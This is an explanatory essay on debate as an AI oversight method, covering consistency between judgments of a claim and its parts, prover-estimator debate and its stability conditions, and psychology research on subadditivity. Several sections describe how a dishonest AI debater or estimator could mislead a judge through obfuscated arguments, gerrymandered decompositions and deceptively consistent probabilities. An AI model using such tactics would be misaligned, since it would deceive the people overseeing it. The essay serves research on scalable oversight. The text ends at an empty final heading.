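# Unpacking effects and subadditivity as tests of whether debate judges treat a claim and its parts consistently

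## What does it mean for a judge to be consistent about a claim and its parts?

Debate is a method for training or evaluating AI systems in which two AI debaters argue over a claim and a judge, usually a person, decides who is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) for questions too hard for people to answer or check unaided. A person who cannot verify a long answer may still be able to verify one small step of it, and a capable opponent has an incentive to find the step where the answer goes wrong.

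A debate therefore replaces a judgment about a large claim with a judgment about a small part of it. This is easier to trust if people judge the claim and its parts consistently. But psychologists have found that the probability people assign to an event often depends on how its description divides it into parts. To apply that evidence to debate, we first need an exact definition of consistency.

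Researchers also use "debate" for a technique in which several copies of a model discuss a question and then take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes that technique from debate before a judge.

### How a debate narrows a claim

In the simplest version of debate, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, then the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the hypothesis that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie, which they leave to experiment. Christiano had already been looking for ways to split complex questions into easier ones, and Irving recalls in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* that debate "became a variant of that scheme".

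*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI writes a large change to a program and defends it. A second AI reviews the change and claims that a certain function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The first AI traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to an outside library, and claims that the library does not behave that way. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company's live system runs a different version from the one documented. The judge can now settle the debate by looking up which version is running, without reading the change.

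The exchange also left most of the program undiscussed. The full reason why a change is safe or unsafe is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows one path through it. Irving and colleagues count on strong debaters to choose a path that is informative about the whole tree. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates between human experts at OpenAI in late 2019 in which the rules narrow the dispute each round. Each debater backs a claim with two to four smaller claims, the opponent objects to some of them, and the next round covers only one disputed objection. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate. Theorists have since developed formal protocols for this kind of narrowing, most recently in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026).

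### How the parts combine

A compound claim is one whose truth depends on several other claims, called its subclaims. A decomposition is a way of breaking it into subclaims, with a rule for combining their answers. The rule matters as much as the list of subclaims, because a claim like "this change is safe to release" can depend on its subclaims in more than one way.

It may be a checklist. The change is safe if it computes the right values, leaks no customer data, does not slow the service down, and so on, and one false item sinks the claim. For a claim that is true only if all its parts are true, probability theory supplies the chain rule:

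P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Here "P(B given A)" means the probability of B assuming A is true. On a longer list, each new item needs a probability given that all the earlier ones hold. In 2025, the alignment team at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used this structure to sketch a safety case for an AI research assistant trained by debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe. This one needs four main claims: that training reached the intended equilibrium, that the system rarely makes errors at that equilibrium, that its error rate will not drift in use, and that errors at that rate cannot do unacceptable harm. For simplicity, the team treated each claim as either true or false, but noted that a real safety case would do better to use probabilities.

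The opposite claim, "this change will cause an outage", is true if any one of several things happens. If those things exclude one another, their probabilities add. Suppose the judge sorts possible outages by the component that fails first, and gives 4% to the login page, 3% to payments and 2% to everything else. The probability of an outage is then 9%. Causes that can occur together need a correction, since plain addition counts the overlap twice:

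P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If we don't know how much the parts overlap, we can say only that the whole claim is at least as likely as its most likely part and that its probability is at most the sum of the parts' probabilities.

Often, though, the parts are evidence. Let R be "the change is safe" and S be "the change passed tests that closely imitate the live system". S supports R without guaranteeing it, and R could be true even if S were false. The rule is

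P(R) = P(R given S) × P(S) + P(R given not S) × P(not S)

If the judge gives S 90%, and would give R 95% if S is true and 60% if S is false, then R should get (0.9 × 0.95) + (0.1 × 0.60), or 91.5%. This makes the whole likelier than its part. That would be a mistake on a checklist, where the whole requires every part, but here R can be true without S, because plenty of poorly tested changes are harmless. The judge's rating of S alone puts no limit on R. R is a weighted average of the two conditional ratings, so it has to lie between 60% and 95%. With five pieces of evidence, the judge would need a rating of R for each of the 32 combinations of true and false.

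Claims of this kind do not fit debate well, because a debater can normally win by exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, yet a case built from many weak pieces of evidence may still hold without one of them. Irving and colleagues suggest making debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated their confidence. They add that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

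### Five subclaims at 90%

Suppose the judge rates each of the five items on a checklist 90% likely to hold. What probability should she give to all five holding?

If the items are independent, meaning that learning about some doesn't change the odds on the others, the answer is 0.9^5, or about 59%. But items on a software checklist are seldom independent, because one misread specification can cause several to fail at once.

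Suppose there are 100 changes like this one, and each of the five items fails in ten of them. If no two items fail on the same change, 50 changes have a fault and 50 are clean, so the whole has a probability of 50%. If all five items fail on the same ten changes, 90 are clean and the probability is 90%. Values in between are also possible. For example, the probability is 80% if the first three items fail together in ten changes and the last two fail together in a different ten. By the chain rule, that is 0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.89 × 1.

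A judge who rates each of the five items at 90% and the whole at 80% is therefore still consistent. She would contradict herself if she also rated each item at 90% assuming all the earlier ones hold, because those ratings imply 59% for the whole.

The lower limit of 50% follows from a general theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013). A claim's uncertainty is 100% minus its probability. The uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises, and it can reach that sum if the premises are compatible and the conclusion needs every one of them. If five items each have 10% uncertainty, the whole checklist can have 50% uncertainty, so its probability can be as low as 50%. The upper limit is the probability of the least likely item, because a checklist can't be more likely than any of its items. *Bayesian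 reasoning with ifs and ands and ors* (Cruz, Baratgin and colleagues, 2015) illustrates both limits with two statements at 60% each. Their conjunction must lie between 20% and 60%, so 10% is too low and 70% is too high. Psychologists call the second error the conjunction fallacy.

The gap between the limits widens quickly as the list gets longer. Ten items rated 90% each allow any rating from 0% to 90% for the whole, while five items rated 99% each allow only 95% to 99%. A judge who rates the whole above its lowest-rated item is inconsistent however long the list is. Otherwise, separate ratings of the parts, with no conditional questions, can reveal an inconsistency only when the list is short or its items are nearly certain.

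### The decomposition gap

Decomposition consistency is agreement between a judge's verdict on a whole claim and the verdict implied by the same judge's, or comparable judges', verdicts on its parts. The decomposition gap measures the disagreement:

gap = judged probability of the whole − probability implied by the judged parts

A positive gap means the judge rates the whole higher than her ratings of the parts imply. The judge who gives the checklist 80%, and each item 90% given the earlier ones, has a gap of +21 percentage points. If she gives "this change will cause an outage" 6%, but the three mutually exclusive ways it could happen 4%, 3% and 2%, her gap is −3 points.

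When a judge has rated checklist items only separately, her ratings imply a range of probabilities for the whole claim, and only the distance outside that range counts as a gap. If she rates five items at 90% each, the probability that all five hold can be anywhere from 50% to 90%. A rating of 95% for the whole therefore shows a gap of at least +5 points, and a rating of 80% shows none. An experimenter who multiplied the five ratings to get 59%, then reported a gap of 21 points for the 80% rating, would be assuming that the items are independent, which the judge never assumed.

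The definition requires probabilities because yes-or-no verdicts can conflict even when the probabilities behind them are consistent. For example, a judge who accepts whatever she thinks is more likely than not would be right to accept each of five independent items at 80% and still reject the checklist as a whole, since the probability that all five are true is only about 33%.

A judge can also seem inconsistent because she learned something between ratings or because the claim was broken down badly. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over where the judge should go on vacation, in which Bali looks like the better choice until a debater mentions that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. If she rates the whole claim before hearing such a point and the parts afterwards, the difference may only reflect a sensible change of mind, so both ratings have to rest on the same information.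 In the OpenAI debates, Barnes and colleagues saw dishonest debaters break a physics problem down wrongly, then make claims that were each true but led, within that breakdown, to the wrong answer. A judge who accepts all of those claims and still doubts the conclusion has made no error. The remedy is to treat "these parts together settle the claim" as one more subclaim and have the judge rate it too.

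### Consistent judges can be wrong

A judge may assign 99% to each item on the checklist, given the earlier ones, and 95% to the whole, and the change may still take the service down because the live system had the wrong library version. Her probabilities were consistent, but she was badly misinformed, and comparing her answers with one another could not have revealed that.

An inconsistent judge must have made an error somewhere. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, use this fact to find errors where nobody knows the right answer. For example, if a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but a lower chance of surviving the group stage, at least one of the forecasts is wrong. They also tested a superhuman chess engine this way. In some positions, rotating or mirroring the board changed the engine's estimate of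 a player's winning chances by as much as 69%, although neither change affects the game. Such tests do not show which answer is wrong. A positive gap may mean that the judge overrated the whole or that she underrated the parts, so the gap alone is no reason to trust her ratings of the parts.

Neither outcome refutes a forecast of 70%, so calling a probability "wrong" needs a precise meaning. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) provided one in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*. Suppose each probability is scored by its squared distance from the outcome, with true as 1 and false as 0, so lower scores are better. For any set of probabilities that breaks the rules of probability, they proved that there is a set that obeys them and scores better whatever the outcome. In their example, one event includes another, just as a checklist item is true whenever the whole checklist is.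 A judge who gives the whole checklist 95% and one of its items 55% scores 0.205 if both are true, 1.105 if only the item is true and 1.205 if both are false. Ratings of 60% and 90% would have scored 0.17, 0.37 and 1.17. The theorem holds for a wide class of scoring rules, but it guarantees only that a better set exists, not that every consistent judge is more accurate than every inconsistent one.

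Whether more consistent judges also tend to be more accurate is an empirical question. Earlier studies of doctors and economists found no link. In *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022) asked 268 people, from poker novices to experts, how often various three-card combinations and equivalent draws of coloured balls would come up. They compared each person's consistency on one set of questions with their accuracy on another, and found a positive correlation on average in all three groups.

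Language models show a similar pattern. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested models from that year on ten consistency rules, including the chain rule and the rule for supported claims, and found that more consistent forecasters were generally more accurate. They then built a forecaster that adjusted a model's answers to make them consistent. This improved consistency on the rules they had optimised for but not on the others, and it did not make the forecasts more accurate.

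## Where does debate theory rely on consistent judgments?

In the mathematical models of debate, people answer only the smallest questions, and a fixed rule turns their answers into a verdict on the larger claims. Because people never rate the whole claim, the models don't account for cases where someone's ratings of a claim and its parts would disagree. Such disagreement can still matter when researchers use a model to justify a real debate. The theory's own consistency requirement applies to one of the AI debaters.

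### A person answers only the smallest questions

Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea with a counting problem. Alice, a debater, states how many primes lie below an enormous number and how many of those are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, so her opponent Bob names the half he disputes. Alice splits that half again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime and do some addition and subtraction along the way, without ever needing an opinion on the total.

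In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) treat human judgment as an oracle, a computer science term for a black box that answers a question in a single step. A set of instructions determines which questions to ask the oracle and what to do with the answers. In their example, a researcher plans a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The researcher will leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw, and people judge whether a study has one. If the debaters disagree about one study, human raters consider only that study and are not asked whether caffeine helps students learn.

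The model allows the oracle to be uncertain, so it can represent people who disagree or waver. One debater states the probability that a rater would see a flaw, say 75%, and wins the dispute if the share of raters who see one is close enough to that figure. But the model treats each answer as an independent draw with a fixed probability, so the same question has the same chance of each answer in every debate.

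In later work, Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply the oracle to claims that debaters break down over several levels. At the bottom level, the correct answer to a question is the oracle's answer. At every higher level, a fixed rule determines the correct answer from the correct answers one level below. For example, the claim that eight steps of a calculation are right is true if the first four and the last four are right, and each set of four is right if both of its pairs are. The rule at each of these levels is to answer "yes" if both answers from the level below are "yes".

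This makes decomposition consistency true by definition, because the correct verdict on the whole claim is the one its parts imply, and the model contains no separate human verdict that could contradict it. The theorems concern whether a debate will reach that verdict, not whether a person who thought about the whole claim would agree with it.

### Where a human gap could still matter

The combining rule may not match what people would conclude. UK AISI states this problem in its safety case, which assumes that a complete debate, with every branch explored and a judge at the end of each, would give mostly true answers. This assumption could fail if a word changes meaning partway through an argument. Suppose "tested" means "ran without crashing" in one subclaim and "gave the right output" in another. Both subclaims might be true and the conclusion false, and judges who see only the smallest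 subclaims might not notice the change in meaning.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano address the misleading breakdowns from the OpenAI debates by adding a question to each round about which answer is better, given the subclaims just stated. This lets a debater dispute how the parts fit together. It also suggests that a decomposition gap could be a sign of a faulty rule for combining the parts, but the model always resolves the gap in favor of the parts.

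Inconsistency can also arise because debaters choose how to break a claim into parts. In the model this choice is harmless, because every question has a fixed correct answer and all valid decompositions of a claim lead to the same verdict. However, UK AISI worries that some protocols do not penalise a debater for making claims at the same level that are inconsistent with one another, which it calls gerrymandering.

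An inconsistent judge gives debaters a similar opportunity, though this is an inference. If her ratings of the separate causes add up to more than her rating of the whole, as in the outage example, a debater who wants a high figure will list the causes, and one who wants a low figure will avoid listing them.

Practical debates also depart from the model because the judge often has to assess everything at once. Irving and colleagues propose a basic game in which she reads the whole exchange, and also describe a prime-counting game in which she checks one number. They present the mathematical results only as analogies for debates judged by people. By inference, applying those results to a judge who votes on the whole transcript requires decomposition consistency. If her overall impression tends to differ from the verdict implied by her answers to the small questions, little about her vote follows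 from a theorem about those questions.

### The obfuscated arguments problem

The original theory also assumed that debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows where Alice's lie is. If he doesn't, a dishonest debater can build an argument that both sides know contains a mistake, even though neither can find it. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem, called the obfuscated arguments problem, in debates between people.

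For example, let N be the product of two different, very large primes that neither debater knows. A quick test shows that N is not prime without revealing its factors, so both debaters know this. The dishonest debater claims that N is prime anyway. She divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of N into ten ranges and says of each that it contains no factor of N. Exactly one of these ten statements is false. If her opponent could reliably identify it, he could factor N by splitting that range into ten and repeating the process. But factoring numbers like N is so hard that widely used encryption depends on that difficulty.

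He can only guess. If he guesses right, she divides that range into ten more, and he has to guess again. After three rounds he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of still being on the false branch, so the claim that reaches the judge is almost certainly true. A debate about a long and correct argument would look much the same to the judge, because one debater would insist that it contains a mistake, and every step the judge checked would hold up.

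Barnes and Christiano doubt that factoring itself would cause trouble, because the honest debater might persuade the judge that mistakes are easy to find in the proof behind his test and hard to find in a list of ranges. Barnes and Christiano found arguments about physics problems harder to tell apart.

They also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". One of these is always false (the second if A is true, the first if A is false), but nobody can say which without knowing whether A is true. An honest opponent who gave each assertion a 50% chance on its own would seem to leave F some chance of being true.

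The chain rule fixes this. He should give A a probability of 50% and "if A, then F" a probability of 0% assuming A is true, so the probability that both hold is 0%. With consistent probabilities, he can say that an argument is wrong without saying which step is wrong.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues build a protocol on this idea. One AI, the prover, answers a question and breaks its claim into subclaims. A second AI, the estimator, gives probabilities and never has to point to a mistake. A debate runs as follows:

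1. The prover answers "yes" or "no" to the main question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is "yes". A random draw with that probability earns the prover a small reward if it matches the prover's answer.
2. The prover states whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim in turn, given the answers drawn so far. A random draw with that probability supplies each answer.
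4. The fixed rule combines the answers into 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". If the prover said "too low", it receives this result minus the estimator's earlier probability. If it said "too high", it receives the opposite amount. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the next round tests the estimator's probability for that subclaim in the same way.
6. At the bottom, the human oracle's answer takes the place of the rule's result.

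The stakes rise with each round, so the comparison with human judgment counts most. In the rounds above it, the prover's average reward is

reward = ± stake × (probability implied by the parts − probability given to the whole)

with a plus sign if the prover said "too low" and a minus sign if it said "too high". Suppose the estimator gives the five-item checklist 80%, but its ratings of the items imply 59%, as in the earlier example. A prover that said "too high" gains 0.21 times the stake on average, and one that said "too low" loses as much.

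The quantity in brackets is the estimator's decomposition gap, apart from its sign. The check tests whether an AI's probabilities are consistent from one level to the next. It cannot detect a gap in a person's judgments because no person rates the whole claim.

The protocol may instead hide a gap between a person's rating of a claim and her ratings of its parts. If a human judge gave the same ratings, an estimator that copied her at every level would keep losing 0.21 times the stake. It could avoid the loss by changing its rating of the whole or its ratings of the parts, but the last round ties its ratings of the smallest parts to human answers. Training should therefore push it to abandon her rating of the whole. If this inference from the rewards is right, the protocol would favour her ratings of the parts even when her rating of the whole was correct.

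The estimator can counter the factoring argument by giving probabilities that reflect what it doesn't know. It gives "N is prime" 0%, and gives each of the ten ranges a 90% chance of containing no factor. If the first nine turn out to contain none, it gives the last a 0% chance of containing none, so its probabilities are consistent. The prover must then pick a range, and will probably pick one without a factor, where the estimator's 90% is only 10 points too low. When the prover divides that range into ten, the estimator gives each piece 99%, which is probably only 1 point too low. The prover therefore has little to gain unless it can find the factor.

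Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any prover, there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover cannot, on average, distinguish from the truth. The estimator needs only moderately more computing power than the prover, but the amount rises exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split, so splits have to stay small.

### Stability

The estimator can misuse the same defence. Suppose the claim is that 100 items, divided into ten groups of ten, all hold, and the claim is true. A dishonest estimator gives the whole claim 0%, each group 90% and each item 99%, and chooses conditional probabilities that imply exactly one item fails. An honest estimator facing an obfuscated argument would give the same ratings. They are consistent, and when the debate reaches a single item, the prover can show only that it should have been rated 100% rather than 99%.

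To protect honest provers, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require stability, which limits how far small errors about the parts can change the answer to the whole. Count a correct answer as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Let ε be the largest difference between the estimator's probability for any part and that part's correct answer. A combining rule is stable with factor ρ if

|P(the rule gives "yes") − correct answer for the whole| ≤ ρ × ε

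however the errors are distributed among the parts. They compare the requirement to a common practice in meta-analysis, in which researchers leave out one study at a time to see whether the overall conclusion changes.

Their example of a stable rule is a majority vote, with a factor of 4. In one case that reaches this factor, twelve pieces of evidence bear on a claim, eight of them hold up, and the claim counts as true if more than half do. The verdict is reversed only if at least two of the eight come out wrong. If each has a 1% chance of coming out wrong, the average number of errors among the eight is 0.08. The probability of two or more errors is therefore at most 0.08 ÷ 2, or 4%, which is four times the chance of error for a single piece.

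In the July 2026 version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the definition. The original definition limited the errors in each part's conditional probability, which is its probability given the answers to earlier parts. The corrected definition limits the errors in each part's marginal probability, which is its probability without assuming any answers to the other parts.

If each of the eight pieces has at most a 1% chance of failing whatever happened to the earlier ones, two or more will fail less than 0.3% of the time. But an estimator can give every piece a 1% marginal chance of failing and still make them fail in pairs. If each of the four pairs fails 1% of the time, and no two pairs fail at once, they reverse the verdict 4% of the time, although the prover would see only eight small errors.

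A claim that requires all its parts to be true is much less stable. Suppose it has q parts, all true, and each has probability ε of being judged false. The rule wrongly gives "no" if even one part is judged false, which has probability at most q × ε. The probability reaches that limit when no two parts are misjudged together, so the factor is q. If one part is actually false, the rule can wrongly give "yes" only when that part is judged true, which has probability at most ε, so the factor is 1. The problem therefore affects honest provers with long, correct checklists.

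### How errors grow over several levels

When debaters break a claim down repeatedly, the factor applies at every level. With a factor of 4, errors of 1% in the smallest subclaims allow errors of up to 4% one level up, 16% at the next and 64% at the third. These are worst cases, and errors that don't all go in the same direction will add up to less. With ten parts that must all be true at each level, an error of 1% can become 10% one level up and 100% at the next, which is how the dishonest estimator could give a true claim a probability of 0%.

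The rising stakes counter this growth. If they multiply by 10 each round, the estimator gains 1/1,000 at the start by lying about the 100 items and loses 1/100 at the end, so it does better to tell the truth. If they multiply by only 4, it gains 1/64 and still loses 1/100, so it does better to lie. But a high multiplier makes the reward for an honest answer tiny compared with the largest stakes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows like the multiplier, ρ, raised to the number of levels. For three levels, that is 64 with a multiplier of 4 and 1,000 with a multiplier of 10.

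When a claim is unstable, an honest estimator can still beat a dishonest prover, but an honest prover may not be able to win with a correct argument. UK AISI describes such a protocol as safe for all questions but useful only for stable ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might supply computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims, which can depend entirely on one step, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of noisy evidence.

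Stability in this protocol concerns the estimator's errors. The human oracle is correct by definition, so the theorems don't cover a person whose answers shift with the wording. The 2023 model by Brown-Cohen and colleagues comes closer to that case. It requires that changing the probability of every oracle answer by at most ε changes the probability of the final answer by less than K × ε, for some constant K. They point out that without such a limit, tiny changes can add up over a long computation. For example, a shift of 0.1% in each of 1,000 steps could decide the outcome.

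The same multiplication presumably applies to human mistakes. If people misjudge the smallest subclaims 1% of the time and the error rate grows by up to a factor of 4 at each of three levels, the verdict could be wrong up to 64% of the time. Barnes and Christiano saw a sign of how demanding this is in practice when they mapped out parts of some honest arguments about physics. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the smallest subclaims, which they considered probably unreasonable.

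UK AISI expects random human errors to average out over training, but not systematic ones. Irving adds that systematic bias could make debate unsafe even if every branch were explored, a problem that arises before the choice of protocol. Some researchers are therefore looking for protocols that tolerate a small share of human errors.

### The call for experiments on stability

The theorems don't show whether real arguments are stable. UK AISI's safety case needs a claim that they are, but leaves the space for supporting evidence blank. In its agenda, the institute's alignment team asks whether stability is a problem in practice, and proposes making small changes and measuring their effect on the outcome, with both human and AI subjects. *Cognitive Science*, a page of the institute's wider research agenda, calls specifically for experiments with people and lists this among the questions on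 which the institute knows of no prior work.

A later paper, *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), tests the protocol but not its stability. Guan and Hou trained small language models, with one to eight billion parameters, as prover and estimator on reading-comprehension questions, and used larger models in place of the human oracle. The estimator's probabilities did not steadily improve, the prover's rewards stayed negative or near zero, and subclaims drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support.

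Guan and Hou argue that incentives which work in theory may not be learnable by ordinary training, though they do not consider this a refutation of the protocol. Their models were small and their debates shallow, so the result is weak evidence about stronger debaters. It provides no evidence about how stable human judgments are, because they used no human judges and did not measure how small changes to the subclaims affected the verdict.

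## How does splitting an event into alternatives change how likely people think it is?

People usually rate an event as more likely when its description lists the ways it could happen. If they rate each way separately, the total tends to be even higher. Psychologists have found this pattern among students, mechanics, doctors, lawyers and search planners, though none of them were judging a debate. The events they rated could happen in any one of several ways, like the outage in the earlier example, so the findings do not directly apply to checklists on which every item must hold.

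### Fault trees and causes of death

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) drew one in *Fault Trees* for a car that won't start. Its seven main branches were a weak battery, faults in the starting, ignition and fuel systems, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". They asked experienced mechanics to imagine 100 cases of a car not starting and say how many belonged on each branch. A second group of mechanics did the same with a tree that lacked three of these branches.

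Cars still fail for reasons that a diagram leaves out, so the second group should have counted all the cases from the missing branches under "all other problems". But that branch grew only about half as much as it should have. If the missing branches accounted for 40 cases on the full tree, for example, the second group in effect moved 20 of them to "all other problems" and spread the other 20 over the branches they could see. People who were not mechanics moved an even smaller share to "all other problems". *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly reports that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still did not fully correct for the missing branches.

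Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler report a related effect for causes of death in *Support Theory* (1994). One group put the probability that a death in the United States has a natural cause at 58%. Others gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to any other natural cause. Those three categories cover every natural death without overlapping, so their probabilities should also have added up to 58%, but the total was 73%. If the groups are comparable judges, the decomposition gap is −15 percentage points.

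### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler explained such results by attaching probability to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. "A natural death" and "a death from heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" describe the same event, but a person may find one more convincing than the other. They called each description a hypothesis and gave it a number, its support, that represents how strong the evidence for it seems. Support can come from data, such as the homicide rate, or from an impression, such as how closely a student resembles the stereotype of an engineer.

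Suppose that either hypothesis H or its alternative A is true, but not both. The judged probability of H is its share of the total support:

P(H rather than A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

If H has a support of 2 and A has a support of 8, the judged probability of H is 2/10, or 20%. Doubling both numbers would not change this probability.

The theory also needs a rule for how support depends on wording. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, illustrate it with homicide, where the killer is either an acquaintance of the victim or a stranger:

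s(homicide) ≤ s(homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger) ≤ s(homicide by an acquaintance) + s(homicide by a stranger)

The inequality on the left, implicit subadditivity, compares a packed description with an unpacked one. The inequality on the right, explicit subadditivity, compares one rating of the unpacked description with separate ratings of its parts. In the original theory, the support for an unpacked description equaled the sum of the supports for its parts. Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky relaxed this assumption in 1997 because people often gave the parts more support when they considered them one at a time.

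These made-up numbers show how both inequalities affect probabilities. Someone is estimating how a person died, and all causes other than homicide have a support of 8.

| Hypothesis | Support for it | Support for the alternative | Judged probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| Homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Homicide by an acquaintance | 2 | 10 | 17% |
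| Homicide by a stranger | 2 | 10 | 17% |

Unpacking the description raises the probability from 20% to 27%, and the separate ratings add up to 33%. In the last two rows, the alternative includes the other kind of homicide, so its support is 8 + 2. This assumes that someone thinking about acquaintances gives full weight to strangers as part of "any other cause". If she forgets about strangers, the alternative's support is only 8, and each kind of homicide gets 20%, for a total of 40%.

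Listing the alternatives to an event has the opposite effect. If the question spells out heart disease, cancer and accidents as alternatives to homicide, their support rises above 8 and the judged probability of homicide falls. Tversky and Koehler confirmed this prediction too.

The 15-point gap for natural deaths combines both kinds of subadditivity, because the experiment compared the packed description with the separate parts. To measure how much each contributed, an experimenter would need another group to give a single rating to "heart disease, cancer or another natural cause".

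The inequalities tend to hold, but *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) found that extra detail can also make an event seem less likely.

### Two outcomes add up to 100%, but four do not

The formula implies that the probabilities of a hypothesis and its alternative always add up to 100%, because each probability is that side's share of the total support. This property, called binary complementarity, holds even if someone judges the support for either side badly, as long as she judges it the same way whether she is asked about the hypothesis or the alternative.

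When there are more than two outcomes, people judge each one by comparing it with all the others packed together. Suppose four outcomes each have a support of 1, but people give any three of them, when packed together, a support of 2 instead of 3. They then give each outcome a probability of 1/(1 + 2), or 1/3, and the four probabilities add up to 133%.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tested both predictions in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*. They described a 67-year-old retired farmer with an uncomplicated heart attack to 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four possible outcomes, assigned at random. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. Exactly one of these outcomes must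 occur, so the probabilities should total 100%, but the averages totaled 164% (95% confidence interval 134% to 194%). All four groups overestimated the probability of their outcome compared with published survival figures.

The researchers then gave the same case to 149 fourth-year medical students at the University of Toronto. Half rated the probability that the patient would survive his hospital stay, and the other half rated the probability that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%, with a confidence interval of 94% to 104%. If people exaggerated whatever they were asked about, this total should have been well over 100% too. Redelmeier and colleagues concluded that people overestimate the possibility specified in a question when the alternatives are left vague. People asked about surviving readily think of dying, and vice versa, but people asked about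 "dying within a year of leaving hospital" don't think of the three other outcomes.

Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, make the same argument from other experiments. When people compare two specific hypotheses, the two ratings typically add up to 100%, although the paper also cites some research that complicates this finding.

Asking for a number may help the two answers add up to 100%. *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity of Perceived Certainty* argues that a scale from 0 to 100 makes people divide it between the two hypotheses, which draws their attention to the alternative and makes them more likely to weigh the evidence for both sides equally. The total of 99% is therefore good evidence about numerical ratings but weaker evidence about how certain people feel. Someone who only has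 to say whether she is "fairly confident" might still favour the hypothesis she is asked about.

### Evidence that fits every alternative

When one of several mutually exclusive hypotheses becomes more likely, the others must become less likely by the same amount in total. Support can rise for all of them at once, as when a new piece of evidence makes every suspect in a murder look guiltier. Koehler and colleagues predicted that people would discount the packed alternatives more heavily when the hypothesis in question had strong support. If people instead always discounted the alternatives by the same percentage, multiplying all the supports by the same number would leave every probability unchanged.

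Let w be the support for "not A" divided by the sum of the supports for the separate hypotheses it contains. A value of 1 means that a person counts the alternatives in full, and a value of 0.6 means that they lose 40% of their support when packed together. The researchers proposed a simple formula:

w = 1 − b × s(A)

Here b is a positive number estimated from the data. Suppose four hypotheses have equal support and b is 0.05. If each has a support of 2, w is 0.9, each hypothesis gets 27%, and the total is 108%. If each has a support of 8, w falls to 0.6, each gets about 36%, and the total rises to 143%.

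To test this, Koehler and colleagues asked 115 students and staff at Stanford to guess what various college students were majoring in. They told participants that each student was majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and named one course the student had taken, which was statistics, Western civilization, French literature or modern physics. Participants rated all 16 combinations of course and major. The researchers mixed up the order and changed the students' names to avoid prompting people to make each set of four ratings add up to 100%.

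A separate group of 46 students rated how closely each course was related to each major, on a scale from 0 to 10. Statistics scored between 6.2 and 8.7 for the four majors, while physics scored between 1.6 and 2.5. Western civilization was also closely related to all four, and French literature was not.

Only 7 of the 115 participants gave probabilities that totalled 100% or less. The totals were higher for statistics and Western civilization, the two courses that fitted every major, than for French literature and physics. This difference is the enhancement effect in the paper's title. Poor arithmetic alone does not easily explain it, because the number of majors and the form of the question were the same for every course.

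The researchers found the same effect with crime stories. As Brenner and Koehler describe one of these studies, participants read about a murder with five possible suspects and rated the probability that each was guilty. Some of the evidence implicated each suspect only slightly, and some implicated all of them more strongly. The probabilities added up to more when the evidence was stronger, even though only one suspect could be guilty.

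Brenner and Koehler use an election to explain the heavier discounting. When people estimate a popular incumbent's chances, they may think about why she could lose, such as a scandal, without considering how strong each challenger is. When they estimate an obscure candidate's chances, the obvious way to think about her losing is to consider the stronger candidates who might beat her. The same challenger can therefore get less weight when people judge the incumbent's chances than when they judge the obscure candidate's. In four experiments, Brenner and Koehler estimated a separate weight for each alternative and found that the weights depended on both the alternative and the hypothesis people were rating.

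### Diagnoses, court cases and missing hunters

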